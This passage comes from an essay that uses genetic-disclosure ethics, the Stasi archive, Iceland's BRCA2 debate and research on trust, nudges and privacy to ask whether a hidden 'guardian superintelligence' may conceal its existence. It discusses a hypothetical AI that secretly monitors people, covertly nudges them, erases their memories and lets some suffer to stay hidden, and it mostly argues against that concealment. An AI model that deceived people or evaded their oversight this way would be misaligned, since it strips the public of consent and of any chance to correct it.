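Laurie starts from privacy instead. Cowan, Postan and Sethi (2022), in *'Doing' Medical Law and Ethics*, quote his definition of spatial privacy as a state of "physical or psychological separateness" that others should not invade without due cause. On this view, giving someone unrequested news about their genes can invade their privacy even if they never said they didn't want it. In a reply to Andorno, Laurie agrees that doctors should respect a wish not to know when they have some indication of it, but he prefers privacy as the basis because it also covers harder cases that autonomy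 can't resolve.

In practice, this leads to a presumption of silence. According to the article for the Progress Educational Trust, anyone who wants to give people genetic information they have not sought must justify it with very strong evidence that telling them would do good, for example because a treatment exists. The presumption can be overridden. In *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?*, the bioethicist Benjamin Berkman explains that Laurie's approach weighs, among other things, whether doctors can treat the condition, how severe it is and how likely the person is to develop it.

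One objection is that assuming people don't want to know is paternalistic. Laurie and his co-author reply that assuming they do is equally paternalistic. That seems right, but the two mistakes have different consequences. People can't unlearn unwanted news, which is a reason to stay silent when in doubt. But people who get unwanted news know that someone told them, so they can complain, and doctors can learn from the complaint. People who would have wanted the news may never find out that someone withheld it, so a policy of silence can go wrong for a long time without anyone noticing.

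In *Privacy and the right not to know*, Laurie (2014) recommends discretion rather than turning the presumption into a strict legal duty. This leaves much of the decision to the person who holds the information. He thinks the law is unlikely to offer a remedy for unwanted disclosure, and does not regret this because the judgements involved are subtle.

### Telling as the default

In *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns*, Chico (2012) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by asking what self-determination requires. People who know there may be a result about their risk of Alzheimer's disease can decide not to hear it. Chico thinks that doctors respect a person's autonomy when they follow this decision, even though the person will have less information for later ones.

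Harris and Keywood accept joining a religious order as an autonomous choice. They contrast a monk, who can still leave the monastery, with someone who sells himself into slavery. Chico reads them as likening the refusal of genetic information to slavery. She finds the monk a better comparison, because people who decline a result can usually ask for it later.

Someone who doesn't know there is anything to ask has not chosen to remain ignorant. Chico argues that disclosure then best serves their self-determination, because they can't choose whether to receive the information but can use it in future choices. Autonomy therefore can't justify withholding the information, although some other value might.

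Chico considers the reply that a doctor could do what nearly everyone would choose. Negligence law already assumes that nobody wants to be injured, so perhaps it could also assume that nobody wants certain news. She worries that this replaces self-determination with a judgement about people's welfare. She also finds that people agree too little for the assumption to work. About 80% of people take the test for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer, even though prevention involves removing the colon. Uptake was 59% in a review of breast cancer testing and 39% in a study of an inherited heart condition. Even for Huntington's disease, where uptake is much lower, Chico thinks too many people accept the test for doctors to conclude that people generally don't want to know.

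These figures are also poor evidence about unknown unknowns, because people who consider a predictive test usually already know from their family history that they are at risk. Chico points out that nobody has specific evidence about what people want to hear "out of the blue". People might be more willing to hear an existing result than to take a test, or they might resent a warning they did not ask for.

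Berkman also favours telling people, but only when the information has high medical value. In 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome also look for a short list of dangerous mutations. Doctors would tell the patient about any the laboratory found, without first asking whether the patient wanted to know. After heavy criticism, the college decided to let patients opt out before the analysis.

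Berkman defends something close to the original policy. Doctors would tell patients in advance that the laboratory will look for these findings and return them, but would not ask whether patients would rather not know. A patient who asked not to know without being prompted would receive counselling, and doctors would honour the refusal if the patient still wanted it. The policy covers only findings that strong evidence links to serious disease and that doctors can do something about, so it excludes Huntington's disease.

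Berkman would not ask people, because their answers may not reflect what they want. Many patients don't read consent forms carefully, and a young single adult may want something different after having children. Someone who ticks the wrong box could miss a life-saving warning. He cites a survey by Middleton and colleagues in which 98% of nearly 5,000 people wanted to know about preventable, life-threatening conditions. If hypothetical answers are a good guide, these show the near-unanimity that Chico could not find in the figures on testing, but they support telling people.

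A problem with Berkman's argument is that people who don't read consent forms may also miss the notice about what the laboratory will return, and so not realise they can object. For treatable conditions, his policy probably leads to the less dangerous mistake, but it is still difficult to find out what people want.

### Choosing without hearing the answer

Some ways of asking avoid revealing what the doctor knows. Researchers can ask everyone a general question before they have any results, as Viking Genes did when people joined its newer study. In the formula above, *q* is then 1, so nobody can infer anything from being asked. Berkman's advance notice works similarly, because every patient gets it. Both turn an unknown unknown into a known unknown, which Chico suggests health professionals may have a duty to do where they can. But neither reaches the cousin, who has not joined a study or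 agreed to a test.

Andorno imagines a public register, similar to those for organ donation, where people could record whether they want to know their genetic status. A doctor who learned of the cousin's risk could check it without contacting the cousin, and Laurie accepts recording advance refusals in this way. But the register would settle the matter only if the cousin had used it. Andorno says that doctors should not assume that everyone who has not registered a refusal wants to know. Andorno and Laurie would still disagree about a cousin who had never heard of the register.

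23andMe locked its report on three BRCA mutations that are most common in people with Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, so customers could choose whether to see their result after it existed. They could read their other health reports straight away, but had to take an extra step to open this one, and the company encouraged them to read about the test first. Non-carriers had a locked report too, so customers could not infer their result from the lock. Iceland's web portal for carriers of a cancer mutation also leaves it to people to ask for their own result.

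In the database that Francke and colleagues used, 65% of all customers and 67% of carriers had opened the report. We would expect similar rates if the lock revealed nothing about the result. Among women, 80% of carriers had opened it, compared with 67% overall, but this may be because more of the carriers had relatives with cancer.

The locked report also showed some people that the service they had bought included BRCA testing. Of the 32 carriers interviewed, only 13 said they had known this when they bought it. Most of the 32 opened the report as soon as it was available. We can't assume that everyone who left it closed was refusing to learn the result, because some people who delayed had been too busy or had not noticed the report.

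None of the carriers described themselves as extremely upset by the result, and all but one were glad to know it. That is some evidence against the fear that unexpected news will devastate people. But the interviews included only people who had chosen to look and then agreed to talk about it, so we can't tell from them how people who didn't open the report would have felt.

### What the four accounts imply for a guardian

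On Andorno's account, a defender of concealment can't appeal to a right not to know on behalf of people who have never refused the information. He also thinks the right applies only between doctors and patients, so the defender would need a further argument to extend it to a guardian.

Chico's account is worse for the defender, because it counts the public's lack of choice as a reason for disclosure. Her comparison with the monk doesn't help either, because people can't change their minds about a guardian that is permanently hidden. The defender also can't appeal to what nearly everyone would choose, because only about 54% of respondents in the German survey about a god-like entity preferred not to know.

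Berkman's argument applies less directly to a guardian. He favours automatic disclosure because patients can use the information to prevent serious illness. The comparison would favour telling people about a guardian if they could use the knowledge to correct its mistakes or ask for different kinds of help. If they could do nothing useful with it, the knowledge would resemble the Huntington's results, which he excludes from automatic disclosure. He offers no reason in either case for actively hiding something from people who ask.

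Laurie's presumption of silence gives a defender of concealment the most support. It applies even when no one has expressed a wish, and it requires anyone who wants to disclose to give a reason. A defender could say that news of a guardian would intrude on everyone's peace of mind, that people could not unlearn it and that they could do little about it. Together, these points make a better case for silence than the surveys do, because they don't depend on a majority having chosen ignorance.

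But the presumption can be overridden, and there are strong reasons to disclose a guardian superintelligence. The public might have no equivalent of a treatment, but the guardian's influence would be enormous and its existence would be certain. Tegmark's guardian lets some people suffer to keep its existence secret. If revealing itself would allow it to help them, disclosure would also have a benefit comparable to a cure.

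Laurie's account also concerns information about the person who receives it, such as the cousin's mutation, and a guardian's existence is not a fact about any particular person. The defender might answer that a guardian would produce many personal facts, for example that it had nudged someone into their career, and those facts do fit the account better. But if privacy means psychological separateness, a guardian that secretly monitors people and influences their thoughts has already invaded it, so it can't easily cite their privacy as a reason for not telling them.

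A scientist who discovered the guardian by accident might have a better claim to the presumption than the guardian does. The scientist would not have watched or steered anyone, and would be somewhat like the doctor who learns about the cousin's risk. Laurie's reasoning might support some hesitation before telling the world. The guardian, however, is deciding whether to reveal its own conduct, and its silence protects it from objections.

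Not volunteering information is also different from preventing people from finding it. Laurie's presumption protects people who have not sought the information, so it does not support deceiving those who have. Tegmark's guardian erases people's knowledge of it, which goes well beyond a doctor's decision not to make a phone call.

### Could people choose through a lock?

A guardian can't ask people whether they want to know about it without revealing that it exists, but human researchers could ask. The German interviewers asked about a god-like entity without revealing whether one exists. Their question would have been evidence of such an entity only if people were more likely to ask it in a world that had one. Researchers could ask about a guardian in the same way, and a guardian that monitors everything would presumably see the answers. The survey might make some people uneasy by introducing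 the idea, but they could then say whether they would want to know.

A locked report on whether a guardian exists would be much harder to provide. 23andMe could prepare a report for every customer because its test could distinguish carriers from non-carriers. If there were no guardian, nobody would be in a position to write a report saying so. A real guardian could answer the people who asked, but anyone who asked and got no answer would not know whether there was no guardian or one that preferred to stay hidden.

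The lock also works because each customer has a separate result. One customer's BRCA report reveals nothing about a stranger's genes, though it may give relatives reason to worry. Reports about a guardian would all contain the same answer. The guardian could keep that answer from spreading only by silencing the people who opened their reports or erasing their memories, which would deny them a real choice to know. If it did neither, it would need a way to combine people's conflicting wishes.

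A survey could still weaken the guardian's case for silence. If nearly half of people said they wanted to know, as with the god-like entity, the guardian could no longer treat those people as having expressed no wish. None of the four scholars defends presuming that someone who has asked to know would prefer not to.

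## Two national cases: the Stasi files and Iceland's cancer gene carriers

Laurie and Chico disagree about what a doctor should tell a cousin who has never asked. Germany and Iceland have faced a similar question about whole populations. In Germany, the files of the Stasi, the former East German secret police, contained informants' reports on millions of people. In Iceland, a genetics company can work out which citizens probably carry a dangerous mutation.

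### Opening the Stasi archive

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police. By 1989 it employed some 91,000 people full time and used about 200,000 more as unofficial collaborators, according to Hertwig and Ellerbrock. It tapped telephones, bugged homes and recruited informants among people's colleagues, friends and relatives. Gupta reports in *Deliberate ignorance is useful in certain circumstances, researchers say* that the documents in the Stasi archive would stretch 111 kilometres if laid end to end.

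After the East German state collapsed, its civil rights movement demanded access to the Stasi files. Several prominent West German politicians objected, and the former chancellor Helmut Schmidt thought it would have been best if the files had burned. The parliament of reunified Germany sided with the activists and in December 1991 passed a law that let people apply to a new federal authority to read their own files.

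The authority's first head, Joachim Gauck, argued that every victim of the regime should have the right to see their file. Roland Jahn, a later head, had learned from his own file that his university expelled him because of a tutor's report, and that his lawyer had been an informant while Jahn was in prison. He said that knowing this helped him take back the life the Stasi had stolen from him.

The authority did not send people their files, so those who didn't apply didn't find out what was in them. Hertwig and Ellerbrock report a representative survey of 2,317 former residents of East Germany who were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of these, 973 (42%) thought the Stasi might have kept a file on them, 356 (15%) were sure it had not, and 988 (43%) didn't know. Only 277 of the 973, or 28%, had applied to read their file.

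The survey was unpublished when Hertwig and Ellerbrock cited it, but the archive's records support its finding. If 42% of East German adults thought they might have a file and all of them had applied, the authority would have received about 5.25 million applications. By the end of 2020 it had received nearly 2.17 million, including about 408,000 from West Germany, so East Germans had submitted about a third of the 5.25 million. In DW's *East Germans shy away from Stasi archives*, a representative of the archive questioned whether some two million applicants out of 17 million East Germans was few. The point is fair for the population as a whole, but many of the 17 million were children or had no reason to expect a file.

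The other 72% were not all deliberately ignorant. Some may have meant to apply but never did, and others may have assumed that the Stasi had destroyed their file. The authority found no documents in about two-fifths of applications.

### Why people left their files unread

To find out why people declined, Hertwig and Ellerbrock held a public event at a Dresden museum and gave radio and newspaper interviews inviting people to contact them. Volunteers were eligible if they believed the Stasi had kept a file on them but had not applied to see it. Of the 161 who came forward, 27 gave long interviews, five of them as a pilot, and the other 134 answered a questionnaire at home. The questionnaire listed 15 possible reasons, and respondents could choose as many as they liked.

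| Reason for not reading the file | Share of the 134 |
|---|---|
| The information is no longer relevant | 78.4% |
| A colleague might have been an informant | 58.2% |
| A friend or relative might have been an informant | 54.5% |
| It could damage my ability to trust people | 44.0% |
| The bureaucracy of applying | 40.3% |
| I already know what it contains | 38.8% |
| It is wrong to see East Germany only in terms of the Stasi | 38.1% |
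| It could make me doubt my judgement of character | 30.6% |
| The information is not accurate | 29.1% |
| It could force difficult decisions on me | 27.6% |
| I know people who regretted reading theirs | 22.4% |
| I was a staunch citizen of East Germany | 21.6% |
| Most people around me have not read theirs | 14.9% |
| It would bring back experiences of oppression | 14.2% |
| It would remind me of my own shameful behaviour | 8.2% |

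The most common answer, that the information was irrelevant, is a little misleading. Of the 105 people who said this, only one gave no other reason, and 73 also worried that someone close to them had been an informant. In the interviews, people explained that the file could not change the past. One man who gave this explanation also thought the file's contents could haunt him for life and destroy friendships, which means the information was still relevant to him.

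People could also cite bureaucracy when they had another reason for not applying. One man had filled in the application more than once without sending it, and then said he didn't want to read who had betrayed him. He suspected his former partner.

Many people therefore seem to have been protecting their relationships. The interviewees talked about having their suspicions confirmed, but none considered that the file might clear the person they suspected. Hertwig and Ellerbrock see this as consistent with Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's regret theory, in which people avoid the option they might regret most.

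Others had political reasons. One man refused to ask the new German state for permission to read what he considered his own file. Hertwig told Gupta that, for these people, ignoring the files was a way of taking power away from their former tormentors. This explanation may fit some of them, such as a woman who refused to honour the work of "criminals" by taking it seriously. It fits less well with the fifth of respondents who cited loyalty to East Germany, or the third of respondents who had belonged to its ruling party.

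The percentages describe these 134 people and can't be generalized to everyone who left a file unread. People who answer a public appeal about not reading their file have probably thought about it more than most, and people who had simply forgotten would be unlikely to volunteer. The respondents' median age was 65. None of the 22 people in the main interviews reported severe oppression, such as imprisonment or physical abuse. Hertwig and Ellerbrock suggest that people who suffered it may be the ones who feel they have to read their files. If so, the people most hurt by a hidden power may be the least willing to remain ignorant.

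The volunteers were explaining a choice about their own files and were not asked whether the archive should be closed to everyone else. One interviewee, a former Stasi officer, did object to other people's access. He called the opening of the files the biggest crime after the fall of the Wall because, he said, it destroyed the lives of people who had been informants. He was concerned about the harm to informants, not readers' peace of mind.

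Hertwig and Ellerbrock also mention societies that chose to leave the past alone, such as Spain, which granted a blanket amnesty after Franco's dictatorship. Spain is a better precedent for collective ignorance than the unread Stasi files, because a whole country stopped pursuing the facts. But Spaniards knew they had lived under a dictatorship, and a later generation could reopen the question.

The German archive also let people change their minds. After hearing about a contemporary's experience with her file, one interviewee, aged 80, reconsidered a decision he had held to for years.

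### How deCODE can identify carriers who never gave a sample

Iceland's case concerns information that could save lives. One dangerous variant of the cancer gene BRCA2 is unusually common in Iceland because the population is small and was long isolated. A government committee estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 Icelanders carry this variant (Stjórnarráðið, 2018). Only about 600 people had learned from the national hospital's genetic counsellors that they had a BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation.

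deCODE Genetics, a Reykjavik company owned by the American drugmaker Amgen, has the data to find most of the others. A draft policy from Iceland's health ministry, Heilbrigðisráðuneytið's *Tillaga til þingsályktunar um einstaklingssniðna heilbrigðisþjónustu* (2026), puts the number of people in deCODE's collection with genome-wide data at about 150,000. The company has sequenced the whole genomes of more than 60,000 of them. It can also use a genealogical database that covers the entire nation.

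The company infers missing genotypes from other people's DNA, a method called imputation. Suppose a man and his father have both given samples, and only the man carries the variant. He almost certainly inherited it from his mother, even if she never took part in a study. His sister then has a 50% chance of carrying it. If she has two children who have given samples and neither carries the variant, her chance falls to 20%. If one of them does carry it and their father doesn't, she almost certainly has it too. With samples from nearly half the population, deCODE can make many such inferences. The company has said it can identify most carriers with some accuracy.

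### Why the company could not tell them

In 2013, deCODE and its partners asked the Icelandic data protection authority for permission to infer the genotypes of about 280,000 people they had not tested and link the results to their health records. The authority refused because these people had never consented. It later allowed deCODE to run the calculations internally, as long as the results were not stored or accessible.

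People who had given samples posed a separate problem. Most of deCODE's older consent forms stated that the company would not tell participants their individual results. Iceland's laws on health research covered the use of data to benefit society, but did not provide for telling individuals what researchers had found about them.

deCODE's chief executive, Kári Stefánsson, set out his case against this silence in a GenomeWeb interview that the data protection authority, Persónuvernd (2018), republished. He said that women with the variant have an 86% lifetime risk of a lethal cancer, and that male carriers live seven years less than other men on average. Preventive surgery, by his figures, cuts a woman's risk of breast cancer from 72% to 5%. He asked how likely it was that a woman dying of a cancer caused by the mutation would say she had not wanted to know, and called it "merciless" not to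 approach such women.

His argument appeals only to the hindsight of people who have become ill. A carrier who worried for decades but stayed healthy might judge differently. But if his figures are right, few women with the variant would stay healthy, and the others, if not told, would have lost a chance to act. This is a strong reason to tell carriers, provided they can act on the information.

Helga Þórisdóttir, the data protection commissioner, replied that researchers working under laws written to serve the nation as a group move into health care when they tell individuals about their risks. She thought parliament should decide whether they could do this without consent, and that any system had to respect "the right and will of the individual". Her reply was mainly about who had the authority to decide, and she did not claim that carriers were better off unaware.

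The government committee came closer to that. The health minister had set it up in December 2016 to consider the ethics of telling carriers. It advised against linking imputed results to health records because people had a right not to know. Stefánsson resigned from the committee before it gave its opinion.

The disagreement can arise within a family. The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, has published the story of Ingibergsdóttir, a carrier whose 23-year-old daughter doesn't want to know whether she has the variant. Ingibergsdóttir doesn't want to press her. The daughter knows about the mutation in her family and has chosen not to find out, while a carrier who doesn't know about it has made no such choice. Stefánsson's original plan would have reached both the daughter and the unaware carrier.

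### A portal for people who ask

The committee also suggested letting people look up their BRCA2 results through a public health portal. deCODE opened its own website in May 2018, on the day the committee issued its opinion. Any adult with an Icelandic identity number could log on, read about the variant and its risks, and consent to receive a result. They received a text message a few weeks later, when the result was ready, and had to log on again to see it. People who had never given deCODE a usable sample could provide one for free.

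About 20,000 people signed up in the first 24 hours. Stefansdottir, Thorolfsdottir and colleagues (2020), in *Web-based return of BRCA2 research results*, describe what happened by the end of May 2019:

- More than 46,000 people, about 19% of adults of Icelandic origin in the country, had registered.
- Over 17,000 of them had no usable sample, and about 5,000 of these had given a new one.
- About 34,000 had received a message that their result was available.
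- 352 of the results were positive, and 195 of these people had contacted the hospital's genetic counsellors.

The 352 positive results amount to 14% to 18% of the estimated number of carriers. At least 40 carriers said in an informal online poll that they had used the site after an earlier clinical test, so some of the people who received these results already knew. Even if none of the 352 were among the 600 people the hospital had already informed, about a thousand or more carriers, some of them children, had probably not received a result from either source.

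The portal did reach people who might otherwise never have asked. Of the 172 carriers who told counsellors whether they had known the variant was in their family, 98 said they had not. Like 23andMe's locked report, the portal showed visitors their own results only after they chose to look.

Still, 54 of the 85 who described their feelings reported a negative reaction, and one compared the news to a death sentence. Staff also noticed more worry among these women than among those who came through ordinary counselling, which prepares people for the result before the test. Most of the people counselled later said they were thankful for the chance to know. These carriers had asked for their result and then contacted the hospital, so people who received the same news without asking might take it worse.

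The follow-up tests also revealed a few cases in which a person's presumed parent was apparently not the biological parent. People who had agreed to learn about one cancer variant could therefore find out something they had not asked about.

No one knows why the other 81% of adults did not register. Some may have decided against it, while others may have put it off, already known their status or not cared. The counsellors could not even tell how many of the 34,000 had opened their results.

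### The survey of Icelandic women

Stefánsson cited a survey to argue that the public agreed with him. Jonsdottir, Valdimarsdottir and colleagues (2018), in *Views of Icelandic women towards genetic counseling*, invited women who attended a cancer prevention clinic in Reykjavik in October and November 2015 to fill in a short online questionnaire. The response rate was 69%, and 1,129 women with an average age of 47 took part. Of these, 97% were positive or very positive about using genetic information from existing research to tell carriers their mutation status.

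That is strong support for telling people, but the sample probably overstates it. The survey included no men, and women who go to a clinic to look for early signs of cancer have already shown that they want such information. The question, as the researchers summarise it, was about informing carriers in general. It did not specify whether researchers should do so without consent, so a woman could answer yes while expecting them to ask first. It also did not single out people whose genotypes deCODE had inferred without a sample.

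A smaller share, 83%, were positive about having a BRCA test themselves. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 14% of the women favoured informing carriers without being positive about taking the test. Some of them, though probably not all, may have been among the 7% who had already been tested. The rest were reluctant to be tested but did not want other people kept uninformed. This is a problem for step 4 of the argument, which bases a policy for everyone on people's wishes about their own knowledge.

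About half of the women (49%) worried that a test result could affect their health insurance. Some reluctance to know may therefore come from fear of what others would do with the information, and better legal protection could reduce it.

### Icelandic law in 2025 and 2026

Icelandic politicians have tried several times to change the rules. Læknablaðið, the country's medical journal, reported in 2018 on a bill that would have the Directorate of Health tell people about serious, treatable genetic risks that researchers happened to find. The health ministry issued a regulation on notifying research participants in 2019, then withdrew it in January 2020 with its *Reglugerð um brottfall reglugerðar um tilkynningar til þátttakenda í vísindarannsóknum á heilbrigðissviði* (2020).

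A working group proposed a new approach in July 2025, and the ministry turned it into the draft policy of February 2026. At that point, researchers could still tell someone about such a finding only if that person had already signed a consent form allowing it, so whether people could be told might depend on which study they had joined. Researchers at the Icelandic Heart Association could tell participants about an inherited form of high cholesterol because their consent forms allowed it, while deCODE could not tell its own participants about the same condition. Neither organization could contact participants' relatives.

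Iceland's Ministry of Health expects a new European Union regulation on health data to reverse the default. Once Iceland adopts it, the authorities would presume that people want important findings about their health, and anyone who did not would have to opt out. The ministry wants the law to protect that choice and to let people change their minds later. It also proposes a pilot project in 2027 that would include breast cancer.

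The new default would apply only to findings made after the law changes. For the large amount of data that researchers already hold, the ministry proposes a website where people could consent to hear their results, much like deCODE's portal. A separate draft, Ísland.is' *Reglugerð um tilkynningar til þátttakenda í vísindarannsókn á heilbrigðissviði* (2026), would require researchers to ask new participants from 1 October 2026 whether they want to hear about serious, treatable risks. The ministry notes that nearly everyone agrees when asked, as most participants in Viking Genes did. But the draft covers only studies in which people actively take part, so it would not help someone whose genotype deCODE had inferred.

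### Personal choice and the default of silence

In both countries, the public knew that the information existed. East Germans did not need to read a file to know that the Stasi had spied on people. Icelanders could learn from the news that deCODE was able to identify carriers, and the dispute over what it should do was public. Individuals might not know whether the Stasi had a file on them or whether they carried the variant, but they could ask if they wanted to.

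The choice was more secure in Germany, where a law gave people access to their files, than in Iceland, where deCODE offered its portal voluntarily. German applicants could also learn about other people, since a file might name the friend who had informed on them. The own-information reading has to allow for this, because "information concerning oneself" can't always be separated from information about others. Still, a person who left their file unread did not stop the informant's other victims from reading theirs.

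These cases support letting people choose not to see information about themselves, as long as the existence of that information is public. A comparable guardian would reveal its existence and keep a record of its interventions in each person's life, which that person could read or ignore. Many people might never open theirs, just as many East Germans never opened their Stasi files. This would not show that they would have approved of a guardian that hid its existence.

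Iceland's default might help a defender of concealment more. The state knows many people carry a dangerous variant without realising it, and it has left them unaware partly because of a right that most of them have never claimed. This shows a democratic society can tolerate silence about a fact that matters greatly to the people concerned. It also shows a weakness in relying on people to ask, since many carriers remain unaware. The health ministry thinks marginalised groups and people outside the Reykjavik area are probably less likely to join studies or look for their results, so the silence does not affect everyone equally.

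But the Icelandic rule is based on the need for consent, which would restrict a guardian's actions as well as its announcements. In 2013 Iceland's data protection authority stopped deCODE from calculating people's genotypes for their health records, not just from telling them the results.

Staying silent by default also does not prevent people from finding out. Under the 2026 proposals, a woman who had never given a sample and had lost touch with a brother who carries the variant might still hear nothing from deCODE or the health service. But a friend could tell her about the risk, and she could then ask for a test.

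## What people want to know about those who govern, watch or steer them

The Stasi files and Iceland's cancer gene results contain facts about particular people, whereas the existence of a guardian superintelligence would be a fact about who holds power over everyone. Step 2 of the argument assumes that people would decline to know that too. Research on trust in government, hidden influence, data collection and covert military action is more relevant to this assumption than the medical studies are.

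### Leaving hard problems to the government

The most useful findings for the endorsement claim come from Shepherd and Kay (2012), *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*. They proposed that people who can't make sense of an important issue feel dependent on the government to deal with it, and so trust the government more, because doubting someone they rely on is uncomfortable. They then avoid learning about the issue, since what they learn might damage that trust.

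Shepherd and Kay tested parts of this chain in four studies and all of it in a fifth. The effect sizes in the table are Cohen's *d*, a difference measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Participants | What differed between groups | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 48 students | simple or technical description of two experimental energy sources | technical description raised trust in government to manage them (0.61) |
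| 46 students | simple or technical description of a biofuel | technical description raised perceived dependence on government (0.68) and trust in it (0.61) |
| 163 Americans | 40 or 240 years of oil left | people who found the subject complex were keener to avoid it, but only with 40 years left (0.62) |
| 197 Americans | simple or technical description of the economy | technical description made people hurt by the recession avoid negative (0.34) and vague (0.35) articles more |
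| 58 Canadians | simple or technical description of the economy | technical description raised dependence (0.66), trust (0.75) and the wish to avoid the subject (0.72) |

A defender of concealment could argue that a superintelligence running the world would be much harder to understand than a chapter from an economics book. People might therefore depend on it, trust it and prefer not to look into what it was doing.

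The studies are small, however, and the first study's result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Even if the true effect were as large as the one Shepherd and Kay measured, repeating that study with another 48 people would produce a significant result only a little over half the time. The fourth study had a mixed result. Among people less affected by the recession, those who read the technical description were more interested in the negative articles, not less.

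Attempts to replicate related work have gone badly. Shepherd and Kay draw on compensatory control theory, which holds that people who feel they lack control over their lives compensate by believing more strongly that something else, such as God or the government, is in control. In a well-known 2008 experiment with about nine people per group, Kay and other colleagues found that people reminded of a lack of control believed more in a controlling God. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019). Participants described a good event that they either had or had not controlled, then answered questions that included how far the world's events follow the plan of God or "some type of nonhuman entity", a description that would also fit a guardian.

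Recalling a lack of control made no clear difference to belief. In the United States, belief averaged 3.37 on a seven-point scale after that task and 3.20 after the other one. In the Netherlands, the averages were 2.55 and 2.76. The American data were about 11 times as likely if the task had no effect as if it had one, and the Dutch data about five times as likely.

The writing task also failed to change how much control people felt they had over their lives, so the task may be at fault rather than the theory. Americans who felt less in control did believe somewhat more in a controlling God, but the Dutch did not. Hoogeveen and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 55 studies that put the average effect of threats to control at a correlation of 0.24, which other researchers later reduced to 0.19 to allow for unpublished results. FORRT's *Taking Back Control*, an entry in an online atlas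 of replications, describes two studies from 2025 in which restoring people's sense of control failed to increase trust among those who are especially sensitive to being exploited. None of these studies tested Shepherd and Kay's chain directly, but they give reason to suspect that its true effects are smaller than the published ones.

Even if the causal chain Shepherd and Kay propose is real, it applies poorly to a hidden guardian. Their participants avoided details about oil and the economy, but they knew they had a government, and that knowledge comforted them. People can't take comfort in relying on a guardian they have never heard of, so if compensatory control theory is right, people who feel helpless have a reason to want to know that one exists.

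The fourth study suggests the same thing. The technical description did not make people avoid articles with positive titles, which seemed least likely to challenge the idea that the government could cope. News that a benevolent superintelligence was preventing wars would be similarly reassuring, but it would also reveal that governments had not been keeping the peace by themselves, which people who trusted their government might not want to hear.

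Shepherd and Kay's results also seem to conflict with the medical studies, in which people who trusted the medical system avoided information less. Perhaps this is because patients trusted the people who would give them the information, while readers of the news articles risked learning that the government they trusted was failing. A guardian that announced itself would be the source of the news, like the doctor, but people could hardly trust it in advance without knowing about it.

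### Nudges, hidden and disclosed

Tegmark's protector god steers people through nudges too small to notice. In public policy, a nudge is a change in how choices are presented that influences people without forbidding anything or paying them. A common example is a default, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out.

Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, asked 2,775 people in the United States and Canada about programmes to improve their decisions. In one scenario, respondents chose between two employers, one of which had redesigned its cafeteria. Some read that the cafeteria displayed nutritional information, which would influence them consciously, and others that it had made unhealthy food harder to reach, which would influence them subconsciously. Other scenarios covered shopping, exercise, investment and productivity at work.

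People generally preferred the conscious methods. Half of those who read about a subconscious method thought it worked mostly consciously. When Felsen and colleagues excluded everyone who had misread the method in either direction, the conscious version was more popular in every scenario except productivity. When they included everyone, the difference in the cafeteria scenario was also not statistically significant. People also favoured a programme more if they thought their decisions under it would still be authentically their own.

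This is only weak evidence for or against the endorsement claim. The "covert" programmes were covert only in how they worked, since every respondent read a description of the programme and could choose the other employer. Support for food nudges seems to depend on a similar freedom. Nutrition Insight's *Smart food choice nudges promote public health, new research reveals* reports that researchers found people's support depended mainly on whether they thought a nudge was effective and preserved free choice. The researchers recommended making nudges more transparent and easier to avoid, and a guardian that hides its existence can't do either.

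A guardian might still need secrecy if its nudges stopped working once people knew about them. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". Bruns, Fillon and colleagues tested this in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025) by combining 117 results from 23 publications. Nudges changed behaviour more when a message disclosed them, by a medium-sized margin. A University of Pennsylvania review of 87 tests found that disclosure helped in 38% of them and made no difference in 60%.

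These results probably don't mean that disclosure makes nudges stronger. When Bruns and colleagues kept only the studies that included a group with no nudge, they found no significant effect of transparency. About 88% of their results concerned defaults, and all but two of the studies took place in a laboratory or online. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, also challenges the usual conclusion that disclosure doesn't change the outcomes of nudges. But there is little evidence that simple nudges need secrecy to work.

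Tegmark's guardian hides for a different reason, to protect people's feeling that their lives have meaning. Bruns and colleagues provide a little evidence on this too. Some of their studies measured perceptions, such as whether people felt that a nudge threatened their freedom or were satisfied with their choice, and disclosure had no detectable effect on these. That is mildly encouraging for an open guardian, though learning that a machine has been directing history would be a much bigger discovery than learning that a form had a preselected box.

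### Not checking who gets the data

A guardian that monitors all human activity would also know a lot about everyone. People often give companies their personal data without checking what happens to it, which might suggest that they don't mind being watched as long as they don't have to think about it.

Svirsky (2018), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, tested this on Mechanical Turk workers who were about to take a survey on their health and finances. One group chose between answering anonymously and earning an extra 50 cents by logging in with Facebook, which would show the researcher their profile and email address. Of these, 67% gave up the money to stay anonymous. A second group saw the two payments but had to click a button to find out which one required sharing their profile. The click was free and instant, but 56% did not click, and only 40% of the group refused to share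 their profile for 50 cents.

Svirsky assigned people to the groups at random, so about 27 in every 100 participants in the second group gave up privacy that they would have protected if the choice had been in plain view. Their failure to look doesn't show that they approved of sharing their data. A later version of the work, *Privacy and Information Avoidance* (Svirsky, 2022), reports that people did not behave this way when the button hid a second sum of money instead of a privacy setting, so laziness or confusion is unlikely to explain the whole result.

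*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) offers another explanation. It concludes from an online field experiment that people's privacy choices look inconsistent because they are uncertain about the risks. Svirsky's participants could find out exactly which data they would hand over, but may still have been unsure what harm could follow. Under either explanation, treating their behaviour as informed consent would be a mistake.

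Svirsky happened to run the first round a few weeks before news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. At the height of the scandal, 64% of a new group refused the direct offer of 50 cents, about the same as before. But more people clicked the button, and the share who protected their profile when the setting was hidden rose from 40% to 58%. Forty days later, it had fallen to 46%. People were temporarily more willing to check the setting, though their views about privacy had hardly changed.

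These results weaken step 3. Most people who were shown the facts refused to be watched in exchange for 50 cents, and people chose to see the facts more often when the subject was in the news. Participants also knew about the survey and could see the button. The 56% who did not click it still knew that their privacy might be at stake, which a person under a hidden guardian would not know.

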